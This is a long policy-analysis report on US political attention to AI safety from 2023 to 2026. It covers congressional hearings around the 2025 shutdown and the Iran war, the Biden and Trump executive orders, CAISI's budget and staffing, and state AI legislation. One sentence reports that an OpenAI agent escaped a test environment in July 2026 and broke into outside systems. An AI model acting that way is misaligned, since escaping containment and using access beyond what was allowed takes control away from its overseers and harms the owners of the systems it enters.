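Official strategies take months to write and agencies act on them, whereas tweets are short and take almost no effort. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, coded 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had listed as its key AI strategies, about 2,300 pages in all. Ethics came up in 57 of them and innovation in 59.

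The documents gave ethics much less weight when they explained why AI needed attention. Nearly 96 percent of the focusing events they cited were economic, technical or geopolitical, such as a technical advance or a move by a rival power. Only 10 documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, although the press had covered wrongful arrests, biased hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars. Schiff also counted expert warnings in the 96 percent, but these were rare.

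General statements about ethics often led to no specific policy. When agencies did propose measures on privacy, transparency or trust, they often justified these measures as a way to get more people to use AI. In Kingdon's terms, the documents discussed ethics without presenting it as a problem that demanded action. Schiff coded the documents alone, so no second reader checked the judgments. Nearly all of the texts came from the executive branch, and they predate ChatGPT.

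### Hearings, mentions and bills since 2023

Congress's attention to AI jumped after generative AI tools became popular in late 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at AI hearings in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. The number fell 22 percent between 2023 and 2025, and a new president and a new Congress took office during that period. But most members first encountered generative AI in 2023, so some decline was likely whoever won the election.

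The mix of witnesses also changed, with industry's share rising from 13 percent in the Congress of 2017 and 2018 to 37 percent in the one that began in 2025, while the government's share fell from 35 to 10 percent. Over the whole period, 113 witnesses testified at hearings on general AI governance and 74 at hearings on national security. AI safety is not among the index's twelve subject categories, so a hearing on loss of control could be classified under either of those subjects or another one.

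Attention grew abroad as well. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024, a rise of 21.3 percent. The 2024 total averages only about 25 mentions per country, whereas Chueri and Törnberg's first search found thousands of speeches in fewer than half as many countries. The two counts evidently use different units, so only the direction of change can be compared.

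Little of this attention turned into law. By late February 2026, members of the Congress that began in January 2025 had introduced 145 AI bills and passed one, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. A different definition of an AI bill would change the total but would hardly change the ratio.

### The shutdown of autumn 2025

Yearly totals are too coarse to show whether other issues crowd out AI. Testing that requires dated records from before and after a disruption. The first good opportunity to do so came on 1 October 2025, when Congress failed to fund the government and most federal operations closed. The table uses *Hearings*, a small unofficial list of congressional committee meetings, and counts only meetings whose titles are plainly about AI.

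| Month | House | Senate | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2 | 2 | |
| October 2025 | 0 | 1 | Shutdown begins on the 1st |
| November 2025 | 1 | 0 | |
| December 2025 | 1 | 1 | |
| January 2026 | 3 | 0 | |
| February 2026 | 4 | 0 | Iran war begins on the 28th |
| March 2026 | 2 | 1 | |
| April 2026 | 3 | 0 | |

The list is incomplete. *AI Hearings* (2025), a late-September summary by the law firm Akin Gump, covered four AI hearings, including a House Judiciary session on preemption that the list omits. September therefore had at least five hearings, and the drop in October was steeper than the table shows.

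A drop like this can have two causes. Congress may have held fewer hearings of every kind (lost time), or it may have given AI a smaller share of those it held (lost interest). The number of AI hearings is simply one multiplied by the other:

AI hearings = all hearings × AI's share

Suppose a legislature holds 100 hearings in one month, 5 of them on AI, and 40 the next month, 1 of them on AI. If AI had kept its 5 percent share, the second month would have had 2 AI hearings. Holding fewer hearings overall therefore accounts for three of the four missing AI hearings, and lower interest in AI accounts for the other. *Hearings* does not give the total number of hearings on all subjects, so readers cannot do this calculation for October 2025 from the list alone.

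Comparing the two chambers is a partial substitute. House Speaker Mike Johnson stopped legislative work when the shutdown began, while the Senate stayed in session, according to i2Coalition's *Internet Infrastructure Policy Brief* (2025). The House held no listed AI hearing from 17 September to 18 November. In the Senate, the health and labor committee held one on 9 October. Its chair, Bill Cassidy, had just written to leading AI companies about harm to children, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *Shutdown Heads Into Week Two* (2025). This pattern fits a loss of legislative time better than a loss of interest in AI, because AI hearings stopped entirely only in the chamber that had closed. But the Senate held two hearings in September and one in October, a difference that could easily be chance.

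The loss also looks temporary, at least for hearings. Committees were back to three listed AI hearings in January and four in February. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had predicted "further delay" for a national AI framework, and R Street's *Shutdown could delay Congress ‘getting serious’ about AI policy* named Ted Cruz's proposal for an AI "sandbox" and Josh Hawley's bill on evaluating AI risks among the stalled measures. A postponed hearing is easy to reschedule, but a delayed bill may lose its sponsor's attention or its place in a negotiation, which the list of hearings would not show.

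Outside Congress, the shutdown reduced the government's capacity to oversee technology, whether or not interest in doing so had fallen. *October 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the shutdown sent home staff at the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission.

Legislation that crowds the agenda can also bring AI policy to a vote. Earlier in 2025 a large budget bill had "dominated the last few months" (Axios, 2025), and *Hearings* lists only one AI hearing in May and one in June. But the bill also contained a proposed ten-year block on state AI laws. The Senate removed the block by 99 votes to 1, in one of its few recorded votes on AI policy.

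### The Iran war

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is a better test of whether lawmakers lose interest in AI, because Congress stayed open. The war did compete with AI for their attention. In the first week, lawmakers planned to assert their power to declare war, according to BakerHostetler's *The Weekly Hill Update* (2026). By the third week, Congress faced a possible $100 billion request for war funding, a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security, expiring surveillance powers and a bitter Senate debate on the SAVE America Act (Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *March Madness Tech Hearing Lineup Edition*).

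The number of AI hearings barely changed, with seven on the list in the two months before the war and six in the two months after it began. Two of the six took place in the first week of March, and committees had probably arranged them before the fighting started. The other four took place when the war was well under way.

These numbers are too small to rule out a substantial effect. Suppose the normal rate was seven hearings in two months and the war cut it by a third. If hearings occur at random around their average, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of six or more. Interest in AI was also growing, so there might have been ten hearings without the war. In that case, the war could have displaced several hearings even if the count stayed near seven.

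Other records suggest that AI still got some political attention in the spring. In March the White House released a policy framework that sought to override state AI laws, and a group of House Democrats responded with a bill (Nextgov/FCW's *Tech bills of the week* (2026)). On 16 April members of a House subcommittee met to discuss their fears about AI, from chatbots handling government data to a model refusing to let American forces use lethal force (Rep. Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). But introducing a bill or holding a roundtable takes almost no floor time, and floor time is where other issues should crowd out AI most. AI bills also got so little floor time before the war that it could not fall much.

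Other technology issues may also have taken attention from AI. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that data privacy and the surveillance law were the leading subjects of Congress's technology work that month. The same few committees and staff handle these subjects and AI, so a privacy bill could displace an AI bill more directly than a war would.

The previous section also predicted that AI would keep getting policy attention during a war by becoming a defense matter. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that in May the Defense Department announced agreements to run commercial AI on classified networks, and the National Security Agency and Cyber Command launched a joint task force. The war may have sped up this shift but did not begin it. *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that in February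 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were already in open dispute over military uses of its Claude model, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The hearing titles are little help in judging the war's effect, since one of seven was about rivalry with China before the war and two of six after it. None of the thirteen was plainly about accidents or loss of control in frontier models.

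### The months before the election

By 21 July 2026, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year (Duball, 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*). This loss of time was known in advance. The remaining days included the final stretch before the midterms, which could change control of both chambers in 2027.

AI legislation faced obstacles besides the calendar. Duball reported in the same article that Trump had not endorsed Senator Marsha Blackburn's package on AI and children's safety, that the House had left out a central part of the Senate's version, and that Cruz's planned markup had no confirmed date. With more days, these disputes might have continued longer without producing a law. A deadline can also help by forcing negotiators to settle. So the shortage of days alone does not show that a lack of time held back AI legislation.

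Members of Congress took up frontier AI despite the approaching election. In July an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into outside systems, and members introduced several bills on frontier AI security that month (Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026)). Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, one of these bills, would require tests before release. The bill was probably in preparation before the public knew whose agent it was, since Warner introduced it on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility, and was already making AI central to his reelection campaign. Although the bill looks like a response to a focusing event, the incident may only have brought it more notice.

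### How to isolate the effect

None of these counts isolates the effect of a war, a shutdown or an election on attention to AI safety. Schiff studied who leads whom, Chueri and Törnberg studied how parties talk about work, and the lists of hearings are too short to show such an effect. Older studies of government speeches and statutes support the general idea that issues crowd each other out, but much of their evidence comes from shares that must add up to 100 percent, so a rise in one issue's share always means a fall elsewhere.

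A better study would start by collecting every speech, hearing and post by members of Congress and sorting them by topic, as Barberá and colleagues did with tweets. It would split AI into at least safety, jobs, military use, energy and competition with China, so that a rise in attention to one could not hide a fall in another. This would also help test the claim that talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms.

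The researchers would then leave speeches about the war out of the total and measure AI safety as a share of the rest, so that its share would not fall automatically. They would also need a comparison group, since attention to AI was rising anyway. Members of the armed services and foreign affairs committees had more war business than their colleagues. Suppose their AI safety share fell from 2.0 to 1.2 percent after 28 February, while that of other members fell from 2.0 to 1.8. The estimated effect of the extra war business would be:

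(1.2 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 2.0) = −0.6 percentage points

This comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the war, which the researchers could check against earlier months. It would also miss any effect the war had on all members equally.

House members' social media posts can show whether a shutdown reduced their time for AI safety or their interest in it. Members could not hold hearings in October 2025, but they could still post. If they posted about AI safety as often as before, they had lost time rather than interest, whereas a decline in posts would mean their interest had probably moved to other issues.

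Chueri and Törnberg's collection of parliamentary speeches could support a first cross-country test of whether the war displaced attention to AI. It includes dated speeches up to April 2026, two months into the war, from some countries that the war affected heavily and others that it hardly touched. Researchers would first have to sort the 14,094 speeches that the study excluded because they were not about work, since these would include most of what parliaments said about AI safety.

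## US executive orders, agencies and budgets: what changed when the presidency changed hands

A government can keep talking about AI while cutting the offices that oversee it, so its statements should be checked against its orders, budgets and staffing. The Trump administration took office on 20 January 2025, and by the end of that year it had ended the main federal duty on AI developers, renamed the federal testing unit and begun a campaign against state AI laws. Testing continued on a very small budget, and in June 2026 the administration set up its own testing scheme.

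### What Biden's order required

Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The order required anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing, initially 10²⁶ operations, to report to the Commerce Department. No publicly known model had used that much at the time. The reports covered training plans, the protection of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find dangerous behavior.

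Developers had to report what they found, but the order gave no agency the power to stop a release. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Federal oversight under Biden was therefore limited to requiring developers to inform the government, whereas the bills of late 2026 included powers over releases.

In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute to handle testing. The Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Companies shared details of their models with the Institute voluntarily, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

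### What Trump ended, kept and renamed

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on taking office. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) recounts that a new order made it policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The repeal removed the reporting duty, but federal agencies kept the chief AI officers that Biden had introduced, and the companies' testing agreements survived because they were voluntary.

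In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the Institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from the name and putting more emphasis on promoting innovation. CAISI kept the Institute's pre-release testing, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes as a process dating from the Biden administration that concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models for testing by June 2026, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

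The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It called winning the AI race "imperative" and asked for a private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", as quoted in Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. But it also directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and recommended research on making AI systems easier to understand and control. It did not restore any reporting requirement for developers.

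In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws, telling the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the White House still needed Congress and sent it a legislative framework in March 2026. The law firm Lathrop GPM (2026) treats the December order as background to the testing order of June 2026.

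| Measure | Ended | Kept | Renamed or redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, revoked January 2025 | Developers' duty to report on very large models | Chief AI officers, voluntary testing | Official aim became AI "dominance" |
| AI Safety Institute, June 2025 | "Safety" in the name | Place inside NIST, testing agreements | Became CAISI, with more emphasis on innovation |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No existing duty | National security testing | Competition with China became the main theme |
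| Order on state laws, December 2025 | No state law directly | State laws, unless a court or Congress overrides them | Federal lawyers turned against state rules |

### How a priority becomes capacity

Besides a president's support, an AI testing office needs a mandate, a budget request, an appropriation, staff and access to models. If any of these is missing, the office may be unable to do its job.

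CAISI's mandate is weak because no statute established it. A commerce secretary could rename it and change its emphasis without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

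The federal budget process responds slowly to events. In late March 2026, halfway through fiscal 2026, White House officials were still reviewing the fiscal 2027 request and work on fiscal 2028 was about to begin, according to *NIST Budget Update* by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026). The announcement of a frightening new model in April 2026 therefore came very late for the 2027 request. Through the ordinary process, it would mostly influence money available from October 2027, and public alarm could fade well before then.

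Hiring depends on how far the money stretches. Suppose an AI specialist costs the government $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads:

- $10 million ÷ $250,000 = 40 people
- $20 million ÷ $250,000 = 80 people
- $100 million ÷ $250,000 = 400 people

These figures leave no money for computing, which testers of frontier models need in large amounts. Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, called $20 million "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's later progress.

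Even a well-staffed office can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. Under a voluntary system, a company can stop cooperating if it dislikes the questions. Biden's reporting duty did not require companies to hand over models, but it did require them to give the government the results of their own tests. When that duty ended, the government became more dependent on companies' willingness to cooperate.

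### The money, from fiscal 2024 to fiscal 2027

Trump's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut NIST from $1,156.9 million to $831.9 million. The White House presented the cut as an end to spending on a "radical climate agenda", and its budget outline did not appear to address the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). Gates and Szakal's figures show where the $325 million would have come from:

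- research: 857.2 − 707.2 = $150 million
- a program that helps American manufacturers: 175 − 0 = $175 million

More than half of the proposed cut therefore came from a program not directly connected to AI oversight. The rest would still have hurt CAISI's parent agency, as a side effect of a dispute about climate and the size of government.

Congress refused most of it. The House passed the final bill by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Legislators directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, including up to $10 million for CAISI, with no guaranteed minimum. Congress had set the same maximum for the Institute in fiscal 2024, its first year of funding, so the change of president did not alter it.

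NIST's overall total then appeared to jump by 60 percent, to $1,847.1 million. Almost all of that increase consisted of earmarks, projects that individual members of Congress direct to chosen recipients:

- total increase: 1,847.1 − 1,156.9 = $690.2 million
- increase in earmarks: 405.3 + 257.9 = $663.2 million

Excluding earmarks, NIST's budget rose by about $27 million. Funding for buildings and maintenance grew by $40.2 million, while research funding fell by $13.3 million. NIST planned to protect a few priorities, including critical and emerging technologies and cybersecurity, and spread the cut across its other work. NIST's total budget is therefore a misleading measure of federal support for AI oversight, because it rose sharply in a year when research funding fell.

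The fiscal 2027 budget request included more money for AI at NIST but less for the agency's research overall. In a June briefing, NIST (2026) described a $17 million increase for AI that included an expansion of CAISI. The request for all NIST research was $729.2 million, $114.7 million less than Congress had provided for 2026. House appropriators proposed slightly less than the request, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026).

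The government has committed far more money to promoting AI than to CAISI. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in scientific research, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told lawmakers that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Even spread over ten years, the pledge would provide $500 million a year, fifty times CAISI's maximum funding.

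The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. A dash marks an amount that the cited budget documents do not list separately.

| Fiscal year and stage | Institute or CAISI | NIST research | NIST total | Spending to promote AI | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, enacted | up to 10 | 857.2 | 1,460.0 | — | Gates and Szakal |
| 2025, enacted | — | 857.2 | 1,156.9 | — | Gates and Szakal |
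| 2026, requested | — | 707.2 | 831.9 | — | Gates and Szakal |
| 2026, enacted | up to 10 | 843.9 | 1,847.1 | 30 for shared AI research computing | Gates and Szakal; Federal Budget IQ |
| 2027, requested | part of a 17.0 increase for AI | 729.2 | — | 5,000 pledged, period unclear | NIST; Kovac |
| 2027, House proposal | — | 725.4 | about 1,000 | — | NIST; Hill Heat |

AI safety research has no column because the budget summaries don't list it separately. Some of NIST's $55 million pays for relevant work, such as methods for measuring what models can do, but it also supports standards that help companies sell AI. The $30 million on the promotion side is also hard to classify. It went to the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives academics access to computing and data, and Obernolte defends the program partly as a way to develop "safe and trustworthy AI".

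Jones and Baumgartner's theory of attention predicts budgets that hardly move for years and then jump or collapse. CAISI's flat $10 million budget fits the stable phase, but three fiscal years are far too few to test whether a sudden change follows. An increase to $100 million would be the kind of jump the theory predicts.

### Layoffs, vacancies and the shutdown

An agency can lose staff even when Congress protects its budget. In early 2025 the administration dismissed many federal employees who were still on probation, usually those in their first year or two in a post. The Institute was at particular risk because it was little more than a year old and had few longer-serving staff. NIST's budget summaries give no headcount for the unit, so its losses are hard to measure.

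The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks. According to MeriTalk, by the time of the 2027 budget request it had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration wanted to cut its funding by a further $707 million. The budget office accused the agency of having focused on "censorship", a complaint largely unrelated to AI.

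CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). A part-time leader is poorly placed to recruit specialists or negotiate with companies for access.

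The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days. It ended with a stopgap bill that ran to 30 January, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* reports that Trump signed the full-year bill on 23 January. CAISI's 2026 allocation therefore became law almost four months into the fiscal year. On 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan.

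None of these accounts of the budget describes CAISI's testing during the shutdown, so the shutdown's effect on particular evaluations is unknown. A long lapse in funding would normally stop most of NIST's less urgent work. The delay in planning probably did more harm, since managers who do not know their budget until January are slow to make job offers. The shutdown resulted from a general dispute over spending that did not involve AI.

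### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, saying it was too dangerous for cybersecurity. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026), a personal newsletter, traces the June order to that announcement. A newsletter is weak evidence of the White House's motives, but other documents support the general explanation. In the background section of a summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns of AI that can find and exploit unknown software flaws with little human help. Most of the order deals with cyber defense.

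The White House was ready to sign a version of the executive order on 21 May and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. Some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed it as something "doomers wanted". Trump cancelled the signing and signed a revised version in private on 2 June.

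Accounts differ on how much the revision changed. BGR (2026), a lobbying firm, calls the June order "scaled-back", while Lennett describes the earlier draft as nearly identical. The clearest difference is the period for government access before release, which fell from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing, so the review that the lobbying shortened was already voluntary.

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a scheme with these steps:

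1. Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA develop a secret benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
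5. The developer and the government choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Whether the scheme covers a model depends only on the model's cyber capability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that resisted human control, would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at cyberattacks. CAISI's existing agreements cover biological and chemical risks, but NIST, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role in the new scheme. The order expanded oversight mainly by giving security agencies a larger role.

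It also came without new money, and its provisions are "subject to the availability of appropriations". It gave CISA several jobs to do within 30 days while the administration was asking Congress to shrink the agency. Within a few months, the White House had made AI-driven cyberattacks a higher priority and proposed cutting the capacity to deal with them.

The order was the first of Trump's executive orders to deal directly with evaluating frontier models before release. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, calls it the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluation, but CAISI had already been testing models under the same administration for a year. The order's main novelty was political, because a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy now personally endorsed government access to models before release. Critics attacked the order from both sides. Senator Bernie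 Sanders said that it "does almost nothing to protect Americans", whereas Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought its open-ended terms could give officials increasing control over developers.

### CAISI since the order

CAISI became less visible in the months that followed. By August, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. A center that publishes nothing gives legislators no independent evidence on which to base a law, though secrecy is reasonable for some results, because a detailed account of how a model helps with an attack could help attackers. Publishing nothing also reduces the supply of indicators that might one day force the government to act, which is the first step in Jones and Baumgartner's model.

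In an order of 29 September, Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in new documents. The order left existing laws and regulations unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in less than three years.

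In October the administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributes this to the news site The Information, which also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run the center. At about the same time Trump created his Super Intelligence Force, a four-member team under Jay Clayton that coordinates federal work on AI (Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026)).

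Critics told the Associated Press that officials close to the president could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others argued that the center could gain influence and perhaps money. Both could happen, since an office near the president can get a company's attention more easily, but the public has less reason to trust its verdict when a model passes.

Some technical work continued. On 28 October the company Scale published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). NIST itself took on more work promoting AI. In August it joined the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI, through two centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST,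 2026).

In early November the center still had no permanent head, and its $10 million in funding was about one-eighth of what its British counterpart received. The administration had not explained how it would check whether companies kept the safety promises they made in September.

### The case for lighter rules, and the reply

The administration mainly argues that regulation would slow American companies while China catches up. The Action Plan says that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits from doing so. Stephan Lang, a former State Department official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Roll Call that exporting American AI could also spread American values, since China uses data and networks to monitor citizens and suppress dissent.

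The second argument is about growth at home. Vice President JD Vance warned in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. R Street argues that rules written for hypothetical harms treat developers as guilty until proven innocent, and blames that approach for weak investment in Europe. Some industry leaders also moved towards this view. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the Senate to regulate AI, but two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

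Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute accepts that competition with China is real, but objects that politicians use it to "unlock" other policies, such as preemption, that should be judged on their own merits. Democrats have also cited competition with China to criticise the administration. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, pointed out that the administration had allowed exports of some AI chips to China, and accused it of using export controls as leverage in trade talks.

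Competition with China is a much stronger argument against some forms of oversight than others. If a rival is six months behind, a compulsory 90-day wait before every release would use up half of the lead. A duty to report test results, like Biden's, need not delay anything, because companies can report while development continues. Competition also doesn't justify keeping CAISI small, since its budget places no burden on companies and a short-staffed center may take longer to finish its tests.

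Parts of the industry seem to agree. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations (2026) asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST and CAISI. The signatories included the software company Workday and a software trade association. They argued mostly on grounds of competitiveness and cited Trump's own Action Plan, which suggests that they expected a request based on safety alone to do worse.

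Investment in AI was already rising quickly before January 2025, so its continued rise does not show that removing Biden's reporting requirement helped growth.

### Rejection, inattention or something else

The revocation of Biden's order is a clear rejection because it has a specific date, the party announced it in advance, and the administration replaced the policy with a different one. The December 2025 order rejected state regulation just as deliberately. The June 2026 order explicitly rejected compulsory licensing but accepted voluntary tests.

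The budget looks more like inattention. The 2026 outline apparently didn't mention the Institute, which suggests that it was too small to be worth defending or attacking, and the cuts to NIST and CISA came from disputes over climate and censorship. Congress was somewhat more attentive, but it protected NIST's research as a whole and left CAISI's funding ceiling unchanged.

The vacancies and the halt in publication are harder to classify. An administration might leave the center without a leader because it wanted the center to be weak or because it had other priorities. But moving the center's senior staff into the White House shows that officials were not ignoring it. By late 2026, the better explanation was that the White House wanted control, which could strengthen or weaken oversight depending on how it used that control.

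Comparing the United States before and after January 2025 gives good evidence about the legal changes. Biden would hardly have revoked his own order, and Trump had campaigned on doing so. It is much weaker evidence for the broad claim that AI safety lost priority because the presidency changed hands:

observed change = effect of the new president + effect of everything else that changed

Other things changed around the same time as the presidency, including a new Republican majority in the Senate, growing worry about China and a change of mood in the industry. R Street contrasts a Senate hearing of May 2023, full of proposals for licensing, with one of May 2025 on "Winning the AI Race". Some of that shift might have happened under a Democratic president, but some was probably an effect of the election, since R Street thinks the new White House encouraged executives like Altman to change their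 approach. Comparing two dates does not show how much each factor contributed.

Funding is the best reason for caution about how much the change of president mattered. Axios noted that Congress had funded technology and science far below Biden's requests, and CAISI's funding ceiling was the same under both presidents. Had Democrats kept the White House, the reporting duty would probably have survived, but the testing center might still have had only $10 million a year.

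Policy also changed between 2025 and 2026, under the same president. In May 2025 the White House's budget outline barely mentioned the Institute, and thirteen months later Trump signed an order on testing frontier models. A new and visible cyber threat, rather than party control, can explain this change. The administration still did not adopt Biden's approach. Its new tests were voluntary, secret and run largely by security agencies.

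## State legislatures: bills and votes from 2019 to 2026

The fifty state legislatures consider similar AI bills under different party control, so they offer many more comparisons than a single change of president. They also pass AI laws far more often than Congress does. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University counted nearly 900 state AI bills between 2019 and 2024, of which 142 (about 16 percent) passed.

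### Partisan triggers and subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues studied why the parties agreed on some state AI bills and fought over others. They describe four "partisan triggers" that can lead legislators to think along party lines.

One trigger of partisan division is how a bill defines the problem. A bill on hiring software can address secrecy, which worries people in both parties, or racial bias, on which the parties already disagree. The choice of policy tool matters too, because an audit or a licence raises an old argument about the size of government, whereas a simple notice to consumers seldom does. Stakeholders, the groups that testify and lobby, can divide legislators when businesses oppose civil rights organisations. The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem that handles the bill. A bill handled as criminal justice policy becomes subject to the existing disagreements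 in that field.

When an issue is new, sponsors have some choice about which policy area to attach a bill to. Jacobson and colleagues call choosing the area with the least party conflict "subsystem shopping". A sponsor can do this within one legislature, for example by presenting a bill on police software as a question about schools or about how government uses technology. Venue shopping, by contrast, means trying a different institution, as when campaigners who fail in Congress go to court. Subsystem shopping should become harder as AI acquires its own committees, lobbyists and party positions.

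### What state legislators thought in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT appeared, Jacobson and colleagues invited 7,355 state legislators to take an online survey. Only 129 offices, about 2 percent, took part, from 44 states. Of these, 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73 percent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Answers to these two questions differed little by party, but the parties differed much more on what government should do and on AI in policing and war.

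| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% | 9 |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% | 33 |
| Risks outweigh benefits: content recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 |
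| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 |

Only 8 percent of Republicans favored letting companies regulate themselves, while 53 percent wanted government to monitor AI without formal rules. But Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building government expertise in AI. That gap matters for AI safety because a testing body like CAISI can do little without its own experts.

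The parties also differed on whose advice to take, with Republicans ranking private companies much higher than Democrats did. But on ethical and social questions, both parties on average ranked academics second out of seven groups.

The survey is better at finding large party gaps than at ruling out small ones. It reached roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and with groups of that size chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points:

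1.96 × √(0.25/43 + 0.25/84) ≈ 0.18

The real gap on ethical risks could therefore be zero or about 20 points, rather than the 6 points measured. The legislators who answered were probably more interested in AI than those who ignored the email, and none came from California or Texas. No question covered catastrophic accidents or loss of control, so the apparent agreement on "risks" may not extend to AI safety.

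### Four early cases

States enacted 19 laws specifically about AI between 2019 and 2022. Most set up study groups or encouraged the industry, and only six imposed rules. Jacobson and colleagues examined the testimony, debates and votes on five of those six, which they treated as four cases.

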